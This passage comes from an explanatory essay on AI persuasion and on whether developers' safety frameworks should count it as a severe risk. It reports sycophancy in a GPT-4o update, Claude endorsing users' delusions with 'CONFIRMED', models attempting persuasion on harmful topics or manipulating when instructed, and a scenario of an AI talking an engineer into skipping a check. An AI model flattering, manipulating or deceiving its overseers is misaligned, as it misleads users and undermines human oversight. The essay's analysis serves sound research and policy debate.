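*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which attitudes on other subjects also moved towards the assistant's position. The subjects included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text, and adds that warnings about bias barely helped. If that figure is right, the shift equals about 12 points on a 100-point scale, as large as the effect of a conversation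 with a chatbot that is trying hard to persuade.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how suggestions could change the mind of someone who rejects them. Writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they spent their time reacting to the assistant's ideas instead of coming up with their own. For example, a woman writing about the death penalty might have thought of deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions on her own. If the assistant suggests three true points about wrongful convictions, she might accept one, reject two, and never get round to deterrence.

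Researchers gave all these assistants their slant, though, and *Reactive Writers* acknowledges that the effect on opinions may depend on this. The experiments show that a slant can pass from an assistant to its users, but not that ordinary assistants have a slant worth worrying about.

Fisher and colleagues found some evidence on this question by accident. On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, their neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, so far that the liberal chatbot had no additional effect. The neutral chatbot may have had an unintended slant. Or people may have learned what multifamily housing is and liked the idea, which would be education.

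### Borrowed words

AI has measurably changed how people talk. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) analysed more than a million hours of recorded speech and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase", abruptly became more common in spontaneous speech after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference talks and found that the effect on speech was only beginning to emerge. The first study is better evidence that people have absorbed the words, because a conference speaker may be reading a script that ChatGPT polished.

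This is the best evidence of drift across a whole population, but it concerns vocabulary, and people can start saying "delve" without changing their opinions. To detect drift in opinion, researchers would have to track which arguments people make, and in what order, before and after they start using a chatbot.

### The flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company accidentally changed the way ChatGPT treated people's opinions. An update to the GPT-4o model, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

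OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI thinks the new score and other changes weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

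None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, so they didn't catch the problem. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company released it on the strength of their response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

As with Grok, a sceptic can point out that the company fixed the problem within days and that nobody has shown the update did lasting damage to public debate. The cause is more worrying than the incident, because users liked what was wrong with the model. Competition won't fix a fault that customers prefer, and may even reward the company that flatters them most. A milder version of the update might also have gone unnoticed, since the company's usual measures would all have looked good.

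OpenAI, which runs the most popular chatbot, made more or less the same argument about a common source when it wrote afterwards that "so many people depending on a single system for guidance" gave it a responsibility to adjust.

### Signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead someone to believe something false, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values, which they call "disempowerment".

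The researchers found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They calculate that this would be about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that had 100 million daily. Signs that a user had adopted such a belief, for example by acting on it, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had written for them, appeared in 0.018%. The researchers consider the last two figures minimums, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

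The measurements are rough. Claude rated its own conversations on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe", and over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's. That test is lenient, because a program that rated everything "mild" would also pass it unless many of the test conversations were severe.

The conversations were mostly not about politics. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with about 5% for society and culture and below 1% for software. Where beliefs were at risk, Claude more often endorsed what the user already believed than made something up. In the worst cases, it told people "CONFIRMED" when they described elaborate plots against them. This is a serious problem for those people, but it pushes them towards private theories rather than a shared one.

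Users gave the more disempowering conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, which supports the lesson of the GPT-4o update. The problem also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users sent in as feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude may have changed, or different people may have started sending feedback.

### Gradual disempowerment

The most ambitious argument about unplanned influence is that culture could slip out of human control altogether. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make it as part of a wider case that people could lose power over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing it. Two of the four people who wrote the Anthropic study also worked on this paper, so the study isn't an independent test of it. The part about culture goes roughly like this:

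1. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to spread them. A custom that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, so there was a limit to how harmful culture could get. Kulveit and colleagues support this with research on cultural evolution. The limit was a loose one, as anyone who lived through the twentieth century could confirm.
2. AI starts to do the work that people did in culture, writing the songs and news summaries and acting as friend, tutor and therapist, because it is cheap and endlessly patient. This has clearly begun. There's no good evidence yet that it is replacing people in most of these roles rather than helping them.
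3. People find it costly to stay out once most others use AI to follow the news or make friends. This is plausible, since the same thing happened with smartphones, but it is a prediction.
4. Ideas begin to succeed because AI systems reproduce them easily, even if people gain nothing from them. AI output also returns to the training data and reinforces itself. The main example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney, later models trained on what they wrote, and some of those models will now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. It's a real case, but a single one, and Kulveit and colleagues admit it did little harm.
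5. Culture changes faster than people can learn to resist its harmful parts. The spread of "delve" shows that AI can change a habit quickly, but nobody has shown that harmful ideas now spread faster than people can respond.
6. People lose the ability to steer their culture. In the milder version, human art and debate flourish but become marginal, as Kulveit and colleagues think has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America. In the extreme version, AI systems make culture mostly for each other, and people can neither understand it nor benefit from it. There is no evidence for this step, and there could hardly be any yet.

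*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment on how such a loop might work between a person and a machine. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of a slightly biased AI system. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Using the system made people more biased. But judging faces in a laboratory is very different from choosing a religion or a political party.

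The conclusion also depends on all six steps holding. If each had an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six would be about 26%, which is frighteningly high for an outcome that Kulveit and colleagues think could end in extinction. At 50% each, it would be under 2%, and nobody has a good way to choose between these numbers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their power. That assumption needs an argument, because building advanced AI takes chip factories, power stations and functioning courts, and a society whose institutions had stopped working for people might not keep those running. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI would run them instead, but then their argument depends on machines far more capable than today's, as the older predictions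 of extinction do. Someone who doubts that such machines are coming can reject the last step and still worry about slanted answers and flattery from existing chatbots.

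## Should influence count as a severe AI risk?

AI developers disagree about whether influence belongs among the worst AI risks, and so do people who work on AI safety. OpenAI began treating persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk in December 2023 and stopped in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar risk to its own list of severe risks. The dispute is mainly about which harms are bad enough to delay a release, and less about how persuasive chatbots are.

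These lists appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies. A model that poses a listed risk may need extra safeguards before release. The developer may still work on a risk that isn't listed, but hasn't promised to hold anything back because of it.

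### OpenAI's persuasion category

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act on their own, and persuasion. OpenAI (2023) measured a model's persuasiveness by the kind of human persuasion it could produce at almost no cost. People have to put a lot of work into a polished podcast or a long canvassing conversation, but a model that could match either could produce millions of them.

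| Level | How persuasive the model is | Why it matters, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Like an ordinary newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would be like hiring a large, cheap and fairly skilled workforce for scams or campaigns |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
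| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling countries and extracting secrets |

OpenAI promised to release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any model that still scored critical. OpenAI would therefore not have released a model as persuasive as a country-wide change agent until it had lowered the model's score.

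The gap between OpenAI's medium and high levels is very large. OpenAI didn't say who counts as a country-wide change agent, but presumably it meant someone like Gandhi. The AI that beat champion debaters in the 2026 experiments is much more persuasive than a randomly chosen person, but it hasn't matched Gandhi. His influence also came from decades of organising and several prison sentences, which no test of a chatbot could reproduce. OpenAI admitted that its levels were speculative and said it would refine them.

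The category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). An AI that talks an engineer into sharing a password is a very different problem from one that sways an election, but OpenAI scored them together.

In an update for the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion and said it was revising its framework. By April, its recent models had reached the medium level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

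### Why OpenAI dropped it

The revised framework came out on 15 April 2025. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five of these criteria:

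- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for advanced AI to cause the severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario would cause harm on the scale just described.
- **Net new:** people couldn't bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

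OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which criteria they fail. It also argued that many of these risks need solutions from society as a whole.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that would replace the category: the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and continued investigation of misuse, including influence operations. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

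These measures suit AI propaganda fairly well. An investigator can close the account of someone writing fake news stories, as OpenAI did with the Iranian operatives in 2026. But investigations start after release, so OpenAI can't use them to learn beforehand that a new model is far more persuasive than the last one. OpenAI also mentioned its work on a technical standard for recording where content came from, and its support for state laws on the subject. These might help people recognise a fake photograph, but they wouldn't help someone who knows she is talking to a chatbot and finds its argument convincing.

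OpenAI made the change two months after Vance's speech in Paris and three months before the Trump administration ordered "misinformation" removed from federal guidance. Nothing OpenAI published shows that politics influenced the decision, though some people will find the timing suspicious.

### Do the five criteria rule out persuasion?

Influence can plausibly kill people. During the 1994 genocide, a Rwandan radio station urged its listeners to kill Tutsis. Someone might use AI to spread a rumour that starts a massacre, or to talk people out of a vaccine during an epidemic. Persuasion meets the plausibility criterion, which requires only a believable route from AI to the harm, even though a sceptic can object that political campaigns barely change how people vote and so would hardly turn peaceful people into killers.

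Whether the harm would be severe depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose an epidemic hits a country of 60 million people, and a vaccine lowers each person's risk of death by one in 1,000. A hostile group gets 20% of the population to talk with its chatbot, which puts 3% of those people off the vaccine. Then 360,000 people go without it and about 360 die as a result. That would be a terrible crime, but it falls short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If the chatbot reached 60% of the population and put off 10% of them, about 3,600 would die, which would meet the definition. No known AI campaign has come close to either figure.

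The Rwandan example counts against persuasion on the "net new" criterion, because people could do terrible harm with propaganda long before 2021. But the criterion also covers who can do the harm and how much it costs. In 2021, a government could already pay hundreds of people to write fake posts, but five extremists couldn't have held ten million personal conversations. Soon they might be able to. OpenAI made this argument itself in 2023, when it warned of persuasion at almost no cost. Persuasion therefore probably meets the criterion for small groups, but not for states.

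Measurement is a bigger difficulty. Researchers can measure how far a chatbot moves people's opinions, often to within a point or two on a 100-point scale, but OpenAI's criterion requires a test that tracks the potential for severe harm. A 9-point shift in opinions on railway policy is little evidence of whether a chatbot could start a riot, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment to test that directly.

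However, OpenAI doesn't set such a high standard for biological weapons. Its tests check, for example, whether a model can answer questions about laboratory problems that somebody making a weapon might run into, without anyone actually making one. If a stand-in is good enough for biology, then a chatbot's success in persuading people to make poor decisions with small amounts of money might be good enough for persuasion. The biological test still has an advantage, because a laboratory method that works in one place works everywhere, while an argument that convinces people in Ohio may not convince people in Delhi.

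Some measures of influence are also cheap and quick to run. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, describes a test of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of the unambiguously harmful cases. Among newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried on such topics, but Google's Gemini had got worse. A developer could run this test before every release, though it doesn't measure how persuasive a model is, and a model that tries to persuade may be bad at it.

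The last criterion looks hardest for persuasion to meet. Opinions change slowly, other people can argue back, and most of the effect of a chatbot conversation fades within months. If a harm builds up over years and people can correct it along the way, a company has less need to prevent it before release.

There are two good replies. First, a brief change of opinion can have a lasting result. If a chatbot sways an election, the winner stays in office for years, even if voters forget the conversation within a week. The second reply comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the danger of advanced AI very seriously and strongly opposed the removal. He pointed out that people might never undo the harm, because the AI could persuade them not to. The loss of control over culture that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be irremediable for this reason.

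Mowshowitz's reply depends on an AI far more persuasive than any tested so far. But OpenAI accepts similar reasoning for AI self-improvement, which it tracks because rapid progress could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. It calls that risk "potentially irremediable", though nobody has shown that self-improvement would kill thousands of people at once, either. OpenAI should explain why a potential risk is enough to track self-improvement but not persuasion.

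On balance, persuasion by current models doesn't meet the five criteria, mainly because no existing test tracks severe harm and people can still correct most of the damage. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion was defensible.

OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion off the second list was much harder to justify. That list, the revised framework's "research categories", covers abilities that don't meet the five criteria but could cause or contribute to severe harm. For these, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm might happen, develop better tests and review the evidence periodically. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, even though OpenAI says it can't fully study them because so much of the necessary information is classified. The difficulty of measuring persuasion is therefore no reason to exclude it. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are,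 but it hasn't promised to report the results to the internal group that advises on releases.

### What the definition of severe harm leaves out

Suppose someone uses a chatbot to deceive two million voters, and a candidate who would otherwise have lost becomes president. No one is injured and the economy carries on as before. Under OpenAI's definition, this harm would count for nothing, however many voters were deceived, because the definition doesn't include damage to elections or to people's ability to find out what is true. Those are the harms that most people who worry about AI influence have in mind, so the definition largely settles whether influence is a severe risk before anyone looks at the evidence.

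Influence could count as severe under the economic part of the definition, but this would be hard to prove. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so a president whose policies reduced it by 1% for a year would do $300 billion of damage, which is enough to qualify. Someone would then have to show that the chatbot decided the election, that the policies caused the loss, and that the other candidate would have done better, and economists would still be debating the question years later.

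The 2023 version also defined catastrophe by deaths, serious harm and economic damage, but OpenAI placed persuasion at the high level, citing its effect on elections. The 2025 version applies the definition more consistently.

OpenAI's defence is that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". This concern is reasonable because a company has a limited number of people who can design a good safety test, and testing for political persuasion leaves them less time to test for biological weapons risks. A long list of risk categories also makes it easier for a company to look careful while doing a poor job on all of them.

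Another good defence, which OpenAI didn't give, is that people with opposite politics can agree on how many people an epidemic killed but may not agree on whether an election went badly. If OpenAI promised to withhold any model that damaged public debate, its staff would have to decide what counts as damage, and Andreessen would reasonably ask whose values they were using. The company could avoid much of this problem by testing a model's methods of persuasion instead of their outcomes, such as whether it persuades people by making false claims, whichever side benefits.

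The definition also reflects a choice about whose conduct to worry about. OpenAI's safeguards deal mainly with malicious users and with models that act against people's wishes, so they mostly don't cover a company that slants its own chatbot. Even if OpenAI had kept the persuasion category, it would have offered little protection against this.

### Safety researchers disagree

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-made fakes, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, saw it as an example of the industry's hubris. She said persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children, and to people in authoritarian countries.

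Radsch is right that a chatbot can do terrible harm to a single child. But a framework designed to prevent thousands of deaths at once is probably the wrong tool for protecting that child. The child would benefit more from a chatbot that behaves well around children and from parents who know what it says to their child.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them. OpenAI's models had indeed risen to medium, and a high score would have blocked a release. But a high score meant that a model could act as a country-wide change agent, so OpenAI probably wasn't close to having a release blocked.

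Other people who work on AI safety thought the removal was fine. One researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, told Goldman and Kahn that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation. He added that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than a chemical attack.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that scrutinises AI companies' safety practices, reached a similar view. It says the removal of persuasion "seems right", and expresses some worry about manipulation and deception but less about models changing people's views. The post supports this change despite calling OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety". The version in AI Lab Watch's newsletter also calls the new framework "totally inadequate", especially for models that act against people's wishes.

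Mowshowitz is just as worried about those models but drew the opposite conclusion. He had considered persuasion, which other developers' frameworks lacked, one of the best parts of the 2023 framework. He accepted that society and other parts of OpenAI should handle the medium level, where the danger is scams and ordinary propaganda. But he thought society could not cope with an AI that can convince almost anyone of almost anything. Such an AI could presumably convince its own testers that it was safe. He also argued that a company has to start measuring a danger long before it arrives, since that is the purpose of a preparedness framework.

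Part of this disagreement is about who the AI persuades. AI Lab Watch treats a model that nudges millions of voters as less of a concern than one that deceives the few people in charge of it. The second kind might need only one conversation, in which it persuades a tired engineer to skip a check. OpenAI dropped persuasion of the public entirely, but kept some of the second risk in its research categories. One covers models that undermine their own safeguards, including through deception, and another covers models that carry out long tasks alone, including by social engineering.

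Someone can fear that AI will kill everybody and still think that political persuasion doesn't belong on a list of severe AI risks, so doubt about including it isn't limited to people who want AI to go faster. It would be odd to call that person a safetyist, because they have decided that one danger matters less than another, which safetyists supposedly can't do.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

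Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework in September. In the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur over the course of people's interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result.

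DeepMind labels the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It also agrees with much of the case against including persuasion. When discussing how well a developer should protect such a model from theft, it says that the harm would come relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, and it treats both points as reasons against security measures that would seriously slow innovation. OpenAI could have used the same two points to justify removing persuasion. DeepMind took them as reasons to limit the precautions while still testing for the danger, which seems the better response, because a test is much less of a burden than a delay and its results might show that the worry is unnecessary.

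Asked what Google was doing about the risk, a DeepMind representative told Axios that it had developed new tests that include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) described the results the following March. DeepMind had run nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made simulated investments in some studies and chose between dietary supplements in others. The researchers compared people who used models told to manipulate them, people who used models given no such instruction, and people who hadn't used AI.

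The models used manipulative tactics most often when the researchers told them to. They were least effective on health, and success in one subject didn't predict success in another. Results also differed significantly between countries, and a model that used manipulative tactics more often wasn't consistently better at changing people's minds. These findings partly support OpenAI's doubts about measurement, since a developer that tested a model only on British investors could easily miss what it would do to Indian patients. But the findings also show how to improve the tests, and DeepMind has published its materials so that others can repeat the tests.

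King acknowledges that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world, and choosing a supplement in a paid study is very different from harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) already lists manipulation with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research as one of four areas where severe risk is most likely. But DeepMind hasn't explained how large an effect in such a study would have to be to cause concern, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is applying its own threshold strictly.

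King distinguishes manipulation from "rational" persuasion, which uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest. She defines manipulation as exploiting people's weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices, which is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word. The chatbot that used a funeral to make a smoker quit wouldn't qualify, because quitting did him good. The narrower definition is probably better for a safety test, since few people would want to delay a model's release because it gets people to stop smoking.

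DeepMind's threshold doesn't deal with owner steering either. DeepMind treats manipulation as a form of misuse, and says that background checks and limits on access are enough to control misuse by insiders. Those might stop a rogue employee like the one xAI blamed for Grok's remarks about South Africa, but they wouldn't stop the head of the company.

### Europe, Anthropic and the International AI Safety Report

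The European Union has two sets of rules on manipulation. One is the AI Act's ban, in force since February 2025, on AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An insurer might break this law if its chatbot frightened a man into buying a policy he couldn't afford, but probably not if the policy suited him. The ban doesn't require thousands of victims, so it covers many cases that a safety framework wouldn't.

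The other rules are in a Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary. An earlier draft made tests for disinformation and harm to democracy optional, and Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament objected. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

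Europe reached a different answer from OpenAI largely because it started from a different definition. METR (2025) keeps a copy of one developer's framework that illustrates the European approach. The framework lists the same four risks as the code and defines a systemic risk as one that could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society at large". A manipulated election easily fits that definition. But the definition is vague, since almost anything that upsets enough people might be called a harm to society at large.

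By signing the code, OpenAI agreed to assess, for European regulators, a risk that it removed from its own framework. The removal therefore matters less in practice than either side suggested in April 2025, although a promise to assess a risk is weaker than a promise not to release a model.

Anthropic's position has been somewhere in between. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky but said it didn't yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. Unlike OpenAI, it gave lack of knowledge as its reason, which research such as its study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude might fix.

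The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, lists influence and manipulation among the malicious uses of AI, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It found that in experiments AI-made content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, and that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not widely. That is a fair description of the evidence, and it is compatible with either company's policy, because listing influence as a risk to study doesn't commit anyone to holding back a model.

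### Has OpenAI brought the category back?

OpenAI hasn't restored persuasion to the framework in any published revision. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the whole document. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Its models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI thought its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

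The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, security and how models reason. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. A company willing to pay that much could also afford a few experiments on persuasion, but there is no sign yet that OpenAI plans to add them to its framework.

The Astra case gives some support to Mowshowitz's view that developers should prepare early. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that none of its models had reached the critical level in any category, and that it expected to update its framework before one did. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, so the expected update had not come first.

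Hacking ability may grow faster than persuasiveness, so this doesn't show that a model will soon be able to talk anyone into anything. But OpenAI had defined a critical level for hacking in 2023 and had been testing for it since. If one of its models turned out to be alarmingly persuasive, the framework would no longer contain a level to compare it with.

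## Would acting on the concern restrict speech or slow AI development?

Some ways of acting on the concern would restrict speech, but most would not, and few would delay a new model. The accusation applies well to bans on deceptive election content, several of which American courts have blocked, but poorly to measuring a chatbot's political slant or publishing its instructions.

| Remedy | Who decides | Cost in speech | Delay to AI | Does the accusation fit? |
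|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing how persuasive a model is before release | Developer or regulator | None | Little, unless a high score blocks release | Only if a score can block release |
| Publishing a chatbot's instructions | Developer or legislature | Little | Almost none | No |
| Measuring political slant | Anyone who can use the chatbot | None, unless officials punish bad scores | Almost none | No |
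| Labelling AI-made content | Legislature, platform or advertiser | Depends on the label | None | Sometimes |
| Disclosing that a chatbot is a bot | Legislature or developer | Little | None | No |
| Limiting use by political campaigns | Developer | Moderate | None | Partly |
| Banning deceptive election content | Legislature, then officials and judges | High | None | Yes, on speech |
| Refusing certain topics | Developer | High | None | Yes, on speech |

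### Testing before release

A developer could run a persuasion experiment like those by Hackenburg and colleagues on each new model. Paying 2,000 people £10 an hour to talk with the model for 15 minutes each would cost £5,000. The developer could run the experiment while other staff check the model for security problems, so it needn't delay anything.

A developer can run the test without promising to hold back any model that scores too high. A delay would come from that promise, and an accelerationist can reasonably object to it because nobody knows what score predicts serious harm.

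Tests can also save time. A test for sycophancy might have kept OpenAI from releasing and then withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update. This is only indirect evidence for persuasion tests, because flattery and persuasiveness are different. It is also unclear how much harm a persuasion test would prevent.

### Publishing a chatbot's instructions

A company can publish its chatbot's standing instructions, or system prompt, and the rules it trains the chatbot to follow. After the incident in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts. Anthropic publishes Claude's, and *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the traits Anthropic has trained Claude to have. One trait rules out rhetoric that "could unduly alter people's political views", but doesn't specify how much influence is undue.

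Publishing Grok's system prompt helped a little when Grok began praising Hitler in July 2025, because anyone could read the line about politically incorrect claims and see when xAI removed it. But people noticed the problem from Grok's posts, not from the prompt.

A chatbot's instructions reveal only part of its slant, since the rest comes from training. A company could also publish one prompt and use another, so somebody would have to check that they match. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude set their own political standards, within its usage policy. An advocacy group could offer a slanted chatbot that runs on Claude, and its users couldn't learn about the slant from Anthropic's published prompt.

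Requiring a company to publish its chatbot's instructions would restrict speech only slightly, because the company could still give the chatbot any instruction it likes. Some instructions might help people get around safeguards, but the company could withhold those few lines and publish the rest.

### Measuring political slant

OpenAI's test of political bias has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A second AI model scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

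OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias.

That last figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The test also leaves out how ChatGPT searches the web and chooses sources, which probably matters a lot when a voter looks up a candidate.

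A month later, Anthropic published results for six models from five companies. It gave them 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic has a conflict of interest when it grades its rivals, but it didn't rank its own model first, and it published the test so that others can repeat it. It also had GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two AI graders may share a bias, though. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the biggest gap between them was for Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a helpful-sounding answer that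 hadn't done what the user asked.

GPT-5 did well on OpenAI's test but came fifth out of six on Anthropic's. The tests measure different things, and Anthropic ran Grok with Grok's own system prompt but GPT-5 without one. Anthropic admits that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Its main score doesn't measure accuracy, so a chatbot that wrote equally good essays for a true claim and a false one would look perfectly even-handed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) examines whether a model's position on the Political Compass, a popular quiz, changes when researchers change the language, wording or format of the questions.

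Outsiders can measure slant too. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that in research by its professor Andrew Hall and two coauthors, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted them. But people may call an answer neutral because they agree with it, just as they gave flattering answers a thumbs-up.

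Measuring AI models' political bias restricts speech only if a government acts on the scores. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was stressing its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". That pressure can't fully explain Anthropic's tests, because the company had been reporting on its models' political bias since February 2025, five months before Trump's order. But if a federal contract depended on the score, the officials who chose the test questions would gain influence over what the models say.

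### Labels and bot disclosure

About 30 American states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, though not all require a disclaimer, according to the public radio report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, researchers had found 220 AI-made ads, only about a quarter of which disclosed that they used AI, according to the Jewish Exponent editorial *When Seeing Isn’t Believing*. The editorial opposes a ban and calls for Congress to require labels only on altered depictions of identifiable candidates.

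There is little evidence that labels work, and labelling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. But a label on a fake video serves a different purpose, which is to inform viewers that the event never happened. It is important for a voter to know that Abdul El-Sayed never laughed at a card reading "Celebrate 9/11", even if the ad still leaves the voter with a bad impression.

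People who want to deceive have the least reason to label their content as AI-made. If most AI-made content were labelled, viewers might also be more likely to mistake an unlabelled fake for a real recording.

Bot disclosure rules, which require chatbots to tell people that they are machines, would probably do little about persuasion, since chatbots have persuaded people who knew they were talking to a machine. The rules would be more useful against large numbers of fake accounts if their operators obeyed, but a foreign intelligence agency wouldn't. A platform could enforce disclosure by making every user prove their identity, but people who need to speak anonymously would lose a serious protection.

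### What the courts said about election deepfakes

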